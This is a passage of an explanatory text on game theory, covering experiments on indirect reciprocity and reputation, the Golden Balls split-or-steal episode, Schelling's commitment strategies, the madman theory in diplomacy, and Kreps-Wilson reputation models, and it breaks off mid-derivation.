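Part of the disagreement comes from comparing averages with individuals. Tateishi and Imada review the earlier experiments in *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* and report that about 30% of the players in Swakman and colleagues' study used context when it was free. If three in ten people excuse Ann for refusing to help Dan and the rest blame her, she will still be refused help nearly as often as image scoring predicts. Milinski's comparison of averages could easily have missed a minority of that size.

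People also use context less when they have to pay for it. A price of 5 points, less than 2 euro cents, reduced the share who used it from about 30% to 10%. In a 2009 experiment by Aljaž Ule and colleagues, context also cost a little, and players who looked only at a recipient's own conduct outnumbered those who used context by about two to one.

Milinski's participants had more to keep track of than those of Swakman and colleagues, who deliberately showed only a few decisions at a time. Milinski's watched sixteen rounds of decisions while playing for money themselves. But memory can't be the whole explanation, because some of Milinski's groups could see the context and still made no obvious use of it.

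In a 2005 experiment with 192 people, Gary Bolton and colleagues displayed context automatically. Players cooperated most when they could see it, and they gave more help to people who had refused bad recipients than to people who had refused good ones. Milinski describes these results as similar to his own. Tateishi and Imada count them as evidence that people do use context, and the difference in who got help supports their reading.

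Tateishi and Imada's experiment made context as easy to use as possible. Their 604 Japanese participants read 16 short scenarios instead of playing the game, and rated each donor from 0 (very bad) to 100 (very good). Each recipient had given in either all or none of their last five turns. Before rating a donor, participants had to answer questions showing that they understood what had happened.

Donors who refused a generous recipient scored 16 points lower than those who refused a selfish one, but donors who helped a generous recipient scored only 4 points higher than those who helped a selfish one. Here too, people cared much more about the context of a refusal than about the context of help.

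The experiment also tested whether people make this effort only for their own group. The researchers grouped participants by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. When a donor had helped, the recipient's record affected the rating by about 6 points more if both people belonged to the participant's group than if both belonged to the other group. When a donor had refused, group membership made no detectable difference, so people were about as ready to excuse outsiders as members of their own group.

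One result contradicts the ratings. Tateishi and Imada asked participants whether they would give money to each donor, and the odds of a yes were about three times higher for a donor who had refused a generous recipient than for one who had refused a selfish recipient. The researchers have no clear explanation but suggest that Japanese participants may dislike people who give every time. The paid experiments found the opposite, and they are better evidence of how people act because no real money depended on the answers in this study.

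### Gossip as a substitute for observation

Outside the laboratory, people often learn about others from gossip. In *Gossip as an alternative for direct observation in games of indirect reciprocity*, Sommerfeld, Krambeck and colleagues (2007) tested how well gossip works, using 14 groups of nine students. Players wrote short comments about how others had behaved, and donors read these comments before deciding whether to help. Helpful players got better comments, and donors gave more to players with good comments, so gossip could substitute for direct observation.

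Gossip also influenced donors who could see a recipient's full record. Praise could lead them to help someone who had always been mean, and criticism could lead them to refuse someone generous. In Kawakatsu and colleagues' model, gossip sustains cooperation because people adopt their peers' opinions. But if people do so even against the evidence, as these students did, a liar could ruin someone's reputation.

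Hearing from several people reduces this danger, and Milinski considers multiple comments about the same person fairly reliable. According to *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated* (2022), gossip promotes cooperation only when the people who spread it mean to benefit others.

### Being seen, inside and outside the laboratory

Dirk Semmann and colleagues tested whether people become more generous when others can recognize them later. As Milinski describes, they gave each player two pseudonyms for a public goods game. Players also used one of these names in a helping game, where a good reputation could earn them money. In 20 groups of six, players contributed much more to the public good under the name they used in both games.

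*Powering Up with Indirect Reciprocity in a Large-Scale Field Experiment* (Yoeli et al., 2014) found a similar effect in a much larger experiment outside the laboratory. The experiment, run with an electricity company, invited 2,413 of its customers to volunteer for a program to prevent blackouts. Some sign-up sheets asked for people's names, so that neighbors could see who had joined, and others asked only for a code. Making people identifiable tripled participation, an effect over four times as large as that of offering them $25.

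That result shows that people care what their neighbors think, but indirect reciprocity also requires the neighbors to reward those who join. *Helping in humans and other animals* (2017) makes the same objection to a prominent study that claimed to have found indirect reciprocity in the real world.

The blackout program was also unusually successful. *Does observability affect prosociality?* (2018), which pooled many studies, found that being observed makes people only slightly more prosocial on average. The effect was slightly smaller when people had only a hint that someone might be watching. Milinski cites a study in which a photograph of eyes increased payments into a cafeteria's honesty box, but an earlier analysis by Northover and colleagues found that pictures of eyes had no overall effect.

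van Apeldoorn and Schram (2016), in *Indirect Reciprocity; A Field Experiment*, looked for the missing rewards in an online community whose members provide a free service to travelers. They created profiles that differed only in whether the traveler had previously provided the service to others, and sent 189 requests from them. Members immediately accepted 28.1% of requests from travelers who had helped others and 12.9% of requests from those who hadn't.

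The difference varied by profile. Dutch women with a history of helping had 8 of 30 requests accepted, compared with 1 of 30 for those without one, while Israeli women did no better with such a history. Members may have accepted travelers with a history of helping because it made them seem more trustworthy, rather than because they wanted to reward them. All the profiles contained references calling the traveler a good person, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

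### The closest match among the leading eight

To compare people's judgments with all eight norms, researchers need to vary the donor's reputation as well as the recipient's. Yamamoto, Okada and Suzuki (2025), in *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity*, did this in 18 scenarios in which each person's reputation was good, bad or unknown. Participants treated an unknown reputation as neutral. Their judgments followed a simple pattern:

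- Helping anyone moves the donor up one level, from bad to neutral or from neutral to good.
- Refusing to help moves the donor down one level, unless the recipient is bad, in which case the donor's reputation stays the same.

Yamamoto and colleagues found that a good donor who refuses a bad recipient stays good, as all of the leading eight norms require. In earlier studies, people gave only neutral ratings to donors who refused bad recipients, although such refusals count as good under those norms. The donors in those studies had no reputation to begin with, which helps to explain the difference.

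The eight norms differ in three judgments, and participants' answers rule out every norm except standing (L1). Under consistent standing, L5, stern judging and judging, a good donor becomes bad by helping a bad recipient, but participants still considered that donor good. Under L4 and staying, a bad donor who helps a bad recipient stays bad, but participants thought better of that donor. Under simple standing, a bad donor can become good by refusing to help a bad recipient, which participants didn't accept. Yamamoto and colleagues also describe the pattern in these answers as an extension of standing.

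People change their minds about others more slowly than the standing rule requires. Under standing, a good donor who refuses to help a good recipient should become bad immediately, but participants only lowered them to neutral. A bad donor should become good again after helping one good recipient, but under the participants' rule this takes two acts of help. Standing did well with similarly gradual running scores in Schmid and colleagues' simulations of private assessment.

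Yamamoto and colleagues simulated their three-level rule with shared reputations, using b = 3 and c = 1. When 2% of attempts to help failed and new strategies kept appearing, nearly everyone ended up helping good and neutral people, and cooperation rose to almost 100%. When no attempts failed and no new strategies appeared, the stable strategy was to help only neutral people, and people cooperated about a third of the time.

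People follow standing less closely when they act than when they judge others. Under standing, a good donor should refuse bad recipients, but Engelmann and Fischbacher's donors whose own records were visible often helped people who had mostly refused others. This made sense in their game because nobody could see why a donor had refused. But people sometimes ignore the reason even when they can look it up. Most of Gong and Yang's players responded to context, but only about 30% of Swakman and colleagues' players consistently used it when it was free. A donor who refuses Dan may therefore damage her own reputation, even though most people would excuse her if a researcher asked them.

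## Announcing an irrational-looking move and being believed

The British game show *Golden Balls* ended each episode with a version of the prisoner's dilemma that the two finalists played only once. Each of them secretly chose a ball marked "split" or one marked "steal". In one episode the finalists, Nick Corrigan and Ibrahim Hussein, were playing for £13,600. Neatorama's *Game Theory in Action in a Game Show* quotes the host's explanation of the rules, which gives these payoffs:

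| | Ibrahim splits | Ibrahim steals |
|---|---|---|
| **Nick splits** | £6,800 each | Nick £0, Ibrahim £13,600 |
| **Nick steals** | Nick £13,600, Ibrahim £0 | £0 each |

Finalists could talk before choosing, and they usually promised each other to split, but many were lying. In the 287 episodes that van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler (2012) analyzed in *Split or Steal?*, both finalists split 31% of the time, only one stole 44% of the time, and both stole 25%. A finalist who split therefore lost everything to the other about 42% of the time.

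Nick told Ibrahim, "100 percent, I'm going to pick the steal ball," and promised to give him half the money after the show if Ibrahim split. Ibrahim suggested that they both split, but Nick refused. They argued for 45 minutes, most of which was not broadcast, according to Radiolab's *The Golden Rule* (2023), which interviewed both men. The audience booed Nick, and Ibrahim called him an idiot. Ibrahim eventually gave in and chose split. Nick, who had thought of the announcement before the show, had also chosen split, and each man won £6,800.

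### What Ibrahim had to believe

Suppose Ibrahim was certain that Nick would steal, and thought there was a probability p that Nick would keep his promise to share. Stealing would then earn Ibrahim nothing, while splitting would earn him £6,800 × p on average, or £680 if p was 10%. A post on The Society Pages also argues that splitting was Ibrahim's only hope of getting any money.

He might also have suspected a bluff. Let s be the probability, in Ibrahim's mind, that Nick would really steal. If Nick split after all, Ibrahim would get £13,600 by stealing and only £6,800 by splitting. Splitting is then the better choice only if

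p > (1 − s)/s.

If s is 90%, p has to exceed 11%. If s is 60%, p has to exceed 67%, and if s is 50% or less, no promise is good enough. Nick therefore had to be very convincing when he said he would steal, but keeping his promise only had to seem possible. This helps explain why he rejected every compromise, since any sign that he might split would have lowered s.

Ibrahim also cared about more than money. He told Radiolab that he would rather they both left with nothing than have the other man embarrass him. If being robbed felt as bad to him as losing £1,000, he would have needed p to be above 13% even if he were certain that Nick would steal.

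The plan suits *Golden Balls* because a player who expects the other to steal loses no money by splitting. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, however, helping someone who refuses to help you leaves you 1 worse off. If Ann announced that she would refuse to help Ben, but promised him 2 of the 3 she gained from his help, Ben should help only if he thought she was more likely than not to keep her word.

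### Honor as a reason to keep a promise

The rules could not force Nick to share. Brams and Mor (2019), in *How Lies Induced Cooperation in "Golden Balls"*, rank each player's outcomes from best to worst: winning everything, winning half, both players winning nothing, and winning nothing while the other player takes everything. If Nick cared only about money and status, his best plan would be to steal and keep the money. Ibrahim could foresee this, so he would steal too, and the announcement would change nothing.

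Brams and Mor conclude that Nick also cared about his honor and wanted the studio audience and two million viewers to see him act honorably. His worst outcome would then be breaking his promise, and his best would be splitting in front of everyone. He would share if becoming known as a cheat would hurt him more than losing £6,800.

Their explanation makes a questionable assumption about Ibrahim. In their final version of the game, he gains no more by stealing than if both men left with nothing, even when Nick splits. In reality, stealing when Nick split would have won him £13,600. The assumption fits Ibrahim's expectation that Nick would steal, but Ibrahim told Radiolab that he had always meant to steal too. If he had guessed that Nick would split, he would probably have taken everything.

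So the plan relied on a false belief, and trying it on anyone who had seen the episode would be risky. Brams and Mor compare Nick to King Solomon, who threatened to cut a baby in two to find out which of two women was its mother. They note that Solomon's threat would not have worked in future disputes either.

The episode suggests that an announcement can get someone who would otherwise have defected to cooperate. The evidence is Ibrahim's own account, and in the same interview he admitted inventing a speech by his father to win Nick's trust. One game also can't show how often the plan would work, and a failed attempt would have attracted less attention than this clip. Nick's motives are uncertain too, since Brams and Mor infer them from his choice. A man who simply thought an even split was fair could have done the same.

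*Malleable Lies* (Turmunkh, van den Assem and van Dolder, 2019) studied what contestants said in many such games and found that those who made conditional or merely implied statements about cooperating were less likely to cooperate. Nick's offer to share was conditional on Ibrahim's splitting, so a finalist who had watched the show carefully would have had some reason to distrust it.

### Giving up options on purpose

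Nick's announcement had not committed him to anything, since he could still choose either ball. The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people can make such announcements true. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he argued that negotiators can gain by giving up some of their own options, because the other side then has to make the best of what is left.

In one of Schelling's examples, a house is worth $20,000 to one buyer and $15,000 to anyone else. Any price in between would leave both the buyer and the seller better off. Suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him. If the seller knows about the bet, her best choice is to accept $16,000, so the buyer gains by having made one of his own options worse.

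Similarly, an army that burns the bridge behind it can no longer retreat, so an enemy that hoped to scare it off has to expect a fight.

The economist David Levine gives an example in *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?*. A challenger decides whether to enter a market, and a defender then decides whether to fight or give way. If the challenger stays out, both get 0. If the challenger enters, both lose 2 if the defender fights, while giving way leaves the challenger with 1 and the defender with −1. The defender would rather lose 1 than 2, so a threat to fight isn't credible and the challenger enters. But if the defender first does something that increases its loss from giving way to 3, it would rather fight, so the challenger stays out and the defender gets 0 instead of −1.

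Pride could make giving way less attractive, just as a bet could, because someone who has publicly sworn to fight may find it humiliating to back down.

Schelling noted that a successful promise has to be kept, whereas people who make a successful threat don't have to carry it out and lose something by doing so. If Nick had stolen as he said he would, keeping his promise would have cost him £6,800.

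### The game of chicken

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and a driver who swerves while the other goes straight loses face. These payoffs make a crash ten times as bad as that:

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **You swerve** | you 0, other 0 | you −1, other 1 |
| **You go straight** | you 1, other −1 | you −10, other −10 |

In the game of chicken, the best reply to someone who is certain to go straight is to swerve, so a driver who visibly can't swerve wins. The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn suggested throwing the steering wheel out of the window. He added that this is a problem if the other driver isn't watching or has done the same.

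The other driver doesn't need to be certain that you will go straight. If she thinks you will with probability q, her expected payoff is −q if she swerves and (1 − q) − 10q if she goes straight, so she should swerve if q is above 10%. If her payoff from a crash were −100 instead of −10, she should swerve if q is above 1%.

An unconditional commitment not to cooperate works in chicken but not in the donation game, where the best reply to someone who always refuses to help is to refuse as well. In the donation game, Ann needs to commit to helping if and only if Ben helps, and Ben has to know this before he chooses. Tit-for-tat makes help conditional in this way when people meet repeatedly. In a single meeting, Ann would need something like a contract.

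Drivers who have less to fear from a crash also have an advantage. The MIT Center for International Studies gives the example of a driver in a larger car, who would lose 2 points in a crash instead of 10. She should keep going unless she thinks the other driver is more than 50% likely to do the same. A driver who didn't mind crashing at all would never swerve.

A sane driver can gain the same advantage by convincing the other that she doesn't mind crashing, so it can be rational to seem irrational. McManus's *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (2019) quotes Schelling's remark that many attributes of rationality are "strategic disabilities in certain conflict situations".

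### What a commitment needs and how it fails

For a commitment to change what someone else does, it generally has to meet four conditions.

- The other side has to know about it. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a device that will destroy the world if anyone attacks, but switches it on before telling the Americans, and so it deters nobody.
- It has to be hard to undo. If the house buyer could cancel his bet for $100, the seller could hold out for a higher price.
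- It has to come before the other side makes a binding choice. A driver gains nothing by throwing away the steering wheel after the other driver has done so.
- It has to leave the other side something better than resistance. The seller accepts $16,000 because nobody else will pay more than $15,000, and she would turn down $14,000 however firmly the buyer had committed himself.

Even a commitment that meets all four conditions can fail if the other side makes one at the same time. Suppose the buyer bets that he won't pay more than $16,000 while the seller bets $5,000 that she won't accept less than $19,000. No price now works for both, so the sale falls through and they lose the combined $5,000 gain it would have brought them.

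People can reduce this danger by leaving themselves a way to back down, but then the other side has less reason to believe them. If both sides can still give in and each hopes the other will do so first, they can end up holding out while the delay harms them both, which game theorists call a war of attrition.

In a nuclear crisis, a government may be unwilling to carry out its threat because doing so would be suicidal. Schelling's answer was brinkmanship, in which a government raises the risk of a war that neither side wants until the other side finds the risk unbearable. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) notes that other scholars doubt that nuclear weapons are useful for coercion, especially when a country wants to change the status quo. It also discusses automated nuclear systems, a modern counterpart to the doomsday device.

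### Emotions that are hard to fake

People rarely have a doomsday device or an enforceable bet available when they need one. In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank argued that emotions can serve the same purpose. In his best-known example, Jones owns a $200 briefcase that Smith would like to steal. To prosecute Smith, Jones would have to spend a day in court and lose $300 in earnings. If Jones cared only about money, he would let the theft go, and Smith could safely steal the briefcase. But if Smith knows that Jones would be too angry to let it go, Smith leaves the briefcase alone, and Jones doesn't have to go to court.

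Guilt can make promises credible, much as anger makes threats credible. Someone who would feel terrible about cheating a partner has a reason to keep a promise even when nobody could find out. If others can recognize such people, they can safely cooperate with them, which gives guilt-prone people partnerships that a purely selfish person would miss. Brams and Mor's explanation of Nick's behavior is similar, except that the honor they describe depends partly on an audience.

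Frank's argument requires emotions to be visible and hard to fake. If anyone could look trustworthy without effort, cheats would too, and people would soon have no reason to trust appearances. Frank pointed to signs that most people can't fully control, such as blushing and the movement of certain facial muscles. Later, he and two psychologists let strangers talk for half an hour before playing a single prisoner's dilemma, and the players predicted each other's choices better than chance.

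Some people can still hide their intentions well. Nick, who by his own count had been on 44 game shows, hid his for 45 minutes from someone trying hard to read him.

McManus cites laboratory studies in which people won concessions in negotiations by showing anger or changing their mood unpredictably. She also cites Seanon Wong's work on the Berlin Crisis, a Cold War dispute over the status of West Berlin, which suggests that a leader's anger can influence opponents when the leader is usually calm. That fits Frank's argument, since someone who loses their temper every day reveals little by doing it again.

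### The madman theory

In 1517 Machiavelli wrote that it can be wise to pretend to be mad. The idea became more important once nuclear weapons made many threats too terrible for a sane leader to carry out. In a 1959 lecture, Daniel Ellsberg described a "blackmailer" who threatens another country with war unless it meets a demand. War would be disastrous for both sides, so the threat is believable only if the blackmailer seems mad.

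Ellsberg distinguished two ways of seeming mad. A blackmailer can be unpredictable, so that opponents think he is "at least 1% likely to do anything". Or he can be consistent but have unusual preferences, such as not caring how many people die or refusing to accept anything less than total victory. In the game of chicken, even a 1% chance that the other driver won't swerve might be enough to make a player swerve, if a crash would be bad enough.

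Ellsberg later told McManus that he had meant this as a warning about how America's opponents might behave, not as advice to American leaders. But Richard Nixon embraced the idea. His aide H. R. Haldeman wrote in his memoirs that Nixon wanted the North Vietnamese to hear that he was obsessed with Communism, that "we can't restrain him when he is angry", and that he had his hand on the nuclear button. Nixon expected their leader to beg for peace within two days.

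In 1969 Nixon put American forces on nuclear alert. Fortune (2026) reports that the alert seems to have made the Soviet Union more cautious but didn't end the Vietnam War. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, whose work McManus reviews, conclude that Nixon, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev and North Korea's rulers all failed to convince their opponents that they were mad enough to carry out nuclear threats. These cases don't show what would happen if opponents were convinced. In some formal models, a rational leader can gain by pretending to be mad.

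### Why a threat needs a promise to stop

Schelling pointed out that the threat "One more step and I shoot" deters someone only if it also implies that they won't be shot if they stop. A leader who seems mad may easily convince others of the threat but find it almost impossible to convince them of this implied promise.

Suppose a war would do 100 units of harm to the target of a threat, and giving in would do 10. The target should give in only if doing so lowers the chance of war by more than 10 percentage points. If it expects a 90% chance of war after refusing and a 5% chance after giving in, it should give in. But if the chance after giving in is still 85%, because the leader will soon want something else, the target should refuse. Refusing is just as dangerous as before, but giving in now lowers the chance of war by only 5 points.

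McManus uses this logic to sort perceived madness into four kinds. Opponents may think that a leader weighs consequences but has extreme preferences, or that the leader sometimes doesn't weigh consequences at all. They may also think that either kind of madness is limited to certain issues or provocations (situational) or is part of the leader's character (dispositional).

| Perceived madness | Predicted effect on threats | McManus's case |
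|---|---|---|
| Extreme preferences on some issues | Helpful | Adolf Hitler in the Sudetenland Crisis |
| Irrational when provoked | Potentially helpful | Nikita Khrushchev in the Berlin Crisis |
| Extreme preferences on everything | Harmful | Saddam Hussein against the George W. Bush administration |
| Irrational even when unprovoked | Harmful | Muammar al-Qaddafi against the Reagan administration |

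In her view, leaders benefit most from seeming extreme about a single issue. Opponents who believe a leader will certainly fight over one region, and only that region, face a clear choice and can give in without expecting further demands. They are less sure of war with a leader who merely might lose his temper, so determined opponents may take the risk.

In September 1938 the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, privately described Hitler as "half mad", but after meeting him told his cabinet that he had seen no signs of insanity. McManus argues that British officials thought Hitler was extreme about uniting Germans under one government, and believed or hoped that his demands would end there. Britain and France let him take the Sudetenland, a part of Czechoslovakia where many ethnic Germans lived. In March 1939 he occupied Prague, which had nothing to do with uniting Germans. Britain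 then promised to defend Poland, and went to war when Hitler invaded it that September.

The cases make McManus's distinctions plausible but don't establish them. She chose four leaders who seemed to fit her categories, and she acknowledges that other things, such as how determined their opponents were, also affected the results.

### Do leaders who seem mad get their way?

In *Crazy Like a Fox?*, McManus (2019) tested the madman theory on a large sample. She measured each leader's reputation for madness by how news reports described them, and separated strong reputations from slight ones. This is a reputation for a type, meaning the kind of person others think a leader is. She then examined how often other countries started military disputes with these leaders, and how often the targets of these leaders' own threats and attacks fought back.

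A reputation for madness was harmful for deterrence. Leaders with a slight reputation were about 1.4 times as likely to become targets as leaders with none, and the estimated effect of a strong reputation was much larger. A strong reputation was harmful in every check she reported, including when she used only non-US news sources and when she compared leaders in otherwise similar situations. Leaders whom the press calls mad may still differ from others in ways she couldn't measure.

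The evidence on leaders who made threats themselves is weaker. It comes from 759 disputes, and the target fought back in 42% of them. A strong reputation for madness raised that to about 59%, by a rough calculation from McManus's estimates. But leaders with strong reputations started only about 14 of the disputes, and the effect disappeared when she averaged reputations over five or ten years.

Targets were less likely to fight back when the leader threatening them had a slight reputation for madness and was one whose country had less than about 40% of the two countries' combined military power. This result comes from a 2020 correction to *Crazy Like a Fox?*, in which McManus fixed a coding error in her measure of relative military power.

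McManus's explanation is that other countries don't trust a leader with a reputation for madness to keep the peace. A weak country's leader can do less damage later, so giving in to him is less dangerous. As this explanation predicts, a strong reputation for madness did more harm in the disputes when the threatening country was more powerful. But her results on deterrence don't fit the explanation, because in those results the reputation did more harm to leaders of relatively weak countries.

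### Benefits abroad and costs at home

Real leaders with a reputation for madness usually have a history of aggression too, so it is hard to isolate the effect of seeming mad. Survey experiments can do this by changing only how a leader is described. Schwartz (2023), in *Madman or Mad Genius?*, ran five of them and found more support for the madman theory than most earlier work had. Seeming mad gave a leader limited advantages in bargaining with foreign opponents, but it also had significant drawbacks at home that could cancel them out.

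These results don't necessarily contradict McManus's. A survey experiment can show how people react to a single described threat, but unlike governments, respondents don't have to live with the consequences of giving in or consider what a mad leader might demand next.

Leaders who seem irrational can lose support at home because voters want competent leaders. In *The hidden costs of Trump's 'madman' approach to tariffs*, an article for Responsible Statecraft, Schwartz explains that this disapproval can also weaken a threat abroad. Foreign governments may doubt that an unpopular leader can carry out or sustain a costly policy, and may wait for the leader to give up. Schwartz says the public's likely reaction was a key reason Nixon hid his madman act from Americans.

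### Why the act fails once people know about it

The house buyer in Schelling's example should show the seller the contract for his bet, because the bet still binds him after she understands why he made it. Someone who only pretends to be mad can't explain the strategy, because an explanation would show that they think carefully about consequences, which is what they want others to doubt.

Donald Trump has been unusually open about trying to seem irrational. In 2017, during trade talks with South Korea, he reportedly told his trade representative to tell the Koreans "this guy's so crazy he could pull out any minute" rather than give them thirty days to make concessions. Anyone who reads that instruction learns that he chose to seem crazy as a negotiating tactic, so his apparent craziness is no longer good evidence that he was willing to pull out, though he may have been.

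Backing down even once can convince opponents that a leader is only feigning madness. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that he is mad, and that a mad leader would back down from a costly threat 10% of the time and a sane one 90% of the time. If he backs down once, they should lower their estimate of the chance that he is mad to less than 3%.

Schwartz thinks this is why Nixon's attempt failed, and that Trump may have made the same mistake in 2025 when he paused many of his new tariffs for 90 days before any country had agreed to a deal. Nick didn't have this problem on *Golden Balls*, because by the time Ibrahim found out that Nick had been bluffing, neither of them could change his choice.

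## Building a reputation by imitating an irrational player

On *Golden Balls*, Nick had to seem determined to steal for 45 minutes, and then the game was over. People who deal with each other repeatedly can compare what someone says with what they do, so anyone who wants to pass for an irrational player has to act like one in every round, even when that loses money. A rational player will accept those losses if keeping the other side uncertain earns enough later to make up for them.

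### A partner who might be a tit-for-tat player

Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that a slight chance of facing a tit-for-tat player can overturn the prediction of backward induction. In their main model, only one player is unsure of the other's type, and that other player, if rational, gains by imitating tit-for-tat until near the end of the game.

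Suppose Ann and Ben play ten rounds of the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, choosing simultaneously in each round. Ben is rational, and Ann knows it. Ben thinks there is a 0.4 chance that Ann is a tit-for-tat type and a 0.6 chance that she is rational. As before, we solve the game by working backward from the last round.

1. **Round 10.** There is no future to protect, so Ben refuses, and so does a rational Ann. A tit-for-tat Ann copies what Ben did in round 9.
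2. **Round 9, Ann.** Ben will refuse in round 10 whatever she does, so a rational Ann refuses now.
3. **Round 9, Ben.** Helping costs him 1. If Ann is a tit-for-tat type, she repays him with 3 in round 10. On average that is worth 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so he helps.
4. **Round 8, Ann.** If a rational Ann refuses after Ben has helped her, she saves 1 but shows that she isn't a tit-for-tat type, and Ben refuses from then on. If she helps, his estimate stays at 0.4 and he gives her 3 in round 9. So she helps.
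5. **Round 8, Ben.** A rational Ann will refuse in round 9 anyway, but a tit-for-tat Ann will help him then only if he helps now. He again compares 1.2 with 1, and helps.
6. **Rounds 1 to 7.** Whichever type Ann is, she will help Ben in the next round only if he helps now, so he gives up 1 to gain 3. A rational Ann who refused would save 1 and lose at least 5 over the remaining rounds.

The last step relies on a rational Ann punishing Ben if he refuses. She must do so because a tit-for-tat player would never help someone who had just refused, so forgiving him would reveal that she isn't one.

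If Ann is rational, both players therefore help through round 8. In round 9 Ben helps and Ann refuses, and in round 10 both refuse. Ann earns 19 and Ben 15. If Ann is a tit-for-tat type, Ben earns 21, so his expected payoff is 17.4. If both had been certain that Ann was rational, each would have earned 0. Ben knows he will probably lose 1 in round 9, but he gains more than that in the earlier rounds.

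### When the chance is smaller

Steps 3 and 5 require the chance of a tit-for-tat type, multiplied by b, to exceed c, so that chance must be above c/b, or one third. Tit-for-tat had the same minimum for w, the chance of meeting again, and image scoring had it for q, the chance that a donor knows the recipient's record.

Cooperation ends earlier if the chance that Ann is a tit-for-tat type is below one third. Suppose it is 0.2. If Ben still held that estimate in round 8, he would refuse, because 0.2 × 3 is only 0.6. A rational Ann would then get nothing for helping in round 7. But if a rational Ann were certain to refuse in round 7, helping would convince Ben that she was a tit-for-tat type, so she would want to help.

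The equilibrium lies in between. In round 7, a rational Ann helps with probability one half. If she does, Ben's estimate rises to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3.

At that point he is indifferent between helping and refusing, and he refuses just often enough to make Ann indifferent about having helped. Through round 6, both players always help.

The same calculation for still smaller chances gives the following pattern for a ten-round game.

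| Chance that Ann is a tit-for-tat type | Last round in which both are certain to help |
|---|---|
| Above 1/3 | 8 |
| Between 1/9 and 1/3 | 6 |
| Between 1/27 and 1/9 | 4 |
| Between 1/81 and 1/27 | 2 |

Dividing the chance by three shortens the period of certain cooperation by only two rounds. But in a game of two or three rounds, Ben won't help even at the start if the chance is below one third.

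Kreps and colleagues proved more generally that the number of rounds in which either player refuses has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the length of the game. The limit is loose, as they acknowledge. With b = 3, c = 1 and a 5% chance of a tit-for-tat type, their proof guarantees that a rational Ann will imitate tit-for-tat as long as more than 102 rounds remain. In the equilibrium above, she does so until the last six rounds.

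### Where the doubt comes from

Ann and Ben can cooperate even when Ben knows that Ann is rational, if she isn't sure that he knows. She then plays tit-for-tat in the hope of deceiving him, and he pretends to be deceived because he benefits too. Kreps and colleagues show that one can add further layers of this kind, and that cooperation collapses only when Ann's rationality is common knowledge, meaning that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. The pretence can therefore survive Ben's private disbelief, though publicly announcing that it is a pretence would be much more damaging.

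The choice of tit-for-tat matters because not every irrational type would sustain cooperation. If Ben thought Ann might be someone who always helps, he would have no reason to help her, since such a person would help him anyway. Kreps and colleagues also considered a milder doubt, in which each player suspects that the other might prefer returning help to exploiting it. In equilibrium, the players could then cooperate for a long time, but they could also refuse to help throughout. If only one player had this doubt, refusing throughout was the only equilibrium.

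The commitment type can seem artificial, because a person who simply adds up payoffs from each round would never be committed to tit-for-tat. In *Reputation without Commitment in Finitely-Repeated Games*, Weinstein and Yildiz (2012) answer this objection by replacing that type with a rational player who is unsure what the payoffs are and, given her beliefs, can do no better than play tit-for-tat. Her beliefs must be intricate, especially in long games, and the payoffs she considers possible must differ substantially from the real ones. If everyone knows that the payoffs are close to those of an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, both players refuse to cooperate in every round, however long the game is.

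Guttman's *Rational actors, tit-for-tat types, and the evolution of cooperation* uses evolution to explain why players doubt whether their opponents are rational. In its model, rational players and tit-for-tat types coexist in one population. According to *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, players who know each other to be rational can also cooperate if they are slightly unsure how many rounds there will be.

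### The chain store

The same reasoning applies to players who want to seem aggressive. A chain store has branches in 20 towns, and in each town, one after another, a different competitor decides whether to open a shop. If one does, the chain can give way and share the market or fight a price war. With illustrative numbers, the payoffs in each town are:

| | Chain store | Competitor |
|---|---|---|
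| Competitor stays out | 2 | 0 |
| Competitor enters, chain gives way | 0 | 0.5 |
| Competitor enters, chain fights | −1 | −0.5 |

In the last town the chain has no later competitors to deter, so backward induction predicts that all 20 competitors enter and the chain never fights. The economist Reinhard Selten called this the chain-store paradox, because few people would expect a real chain to behave this way. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 9*, asks what the 101st competitor in a longer game should do after seeing the chain fight the first 100. Backward induction still implies that the competitor should enter, even though its prediction has been wrong 100 times.

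In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) resolved the paradox by supposing that competitors think the chain might enjoy price wars. If they put the chance of this at one in ten, then with the payoffs above, nobody enters the first 17 towns. In most of these towns, even a chain that hates price wars would be certain to fight an entrant, because giving way once would bring in all the remaining competitors. The competitors know this and stay out, so the chain earns 34 from the 17 towns without fighting anyone.

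In the 18th town a competitor enters, because it puts the chance of a fight at only 40%. A chain that dislikes fighting then fights with probability one third. If the chain fights, the next competitor raises its estimate of the chance that the chain enjoys fighting from 10% to 25%, and stays out half the time. In the last town the chain gives way unless it really likes price wars.

In long games, even a very small doubt about whether the chain is rational is enough to deter competitors. If the chance that the chain enjoys fighting is one in a thousand, competitors still stay out as long as more than ten towns remain. This works only if the chain cares enough about the future. With these payoffs, a chain with a discount factor below one third gives way to the first competitor who enters.

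Ann's imitation of tit-for-tat made Ben better off too, but the chain's reputation benefits only the chain. Each competitor scared off loses the 0.5 it would have made from a shared market.

### A limited number of surprises

These results depend on a particular irrational type, and a game with many possible types is usually too hard to solve exactly. In *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, Levine and Fudenberg (1989) instead work out how much a patient player can be sure of getting. One long-lived player faces a series of opponents, each of whom plays once and sees what happened before. The fixed strategy to which the long-lived player would most like to commit is called the Stackelberg strategy. For the chain store, it is to fight every competitor. If opponents think there is any chance that the player is committed to this strategy, a sufficiently patient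 player earns almost as much in every equilibrium as a player who really was committed.

The proof counts surprises. Suppose the chain fights every time, there is no last town, and competitors start with a one in a thousand estimate that the chain is a committed fighter. By Bayes' rule, a fight changes the estimate to

new estimate = old estimate / probability the competitor gave to a fight.

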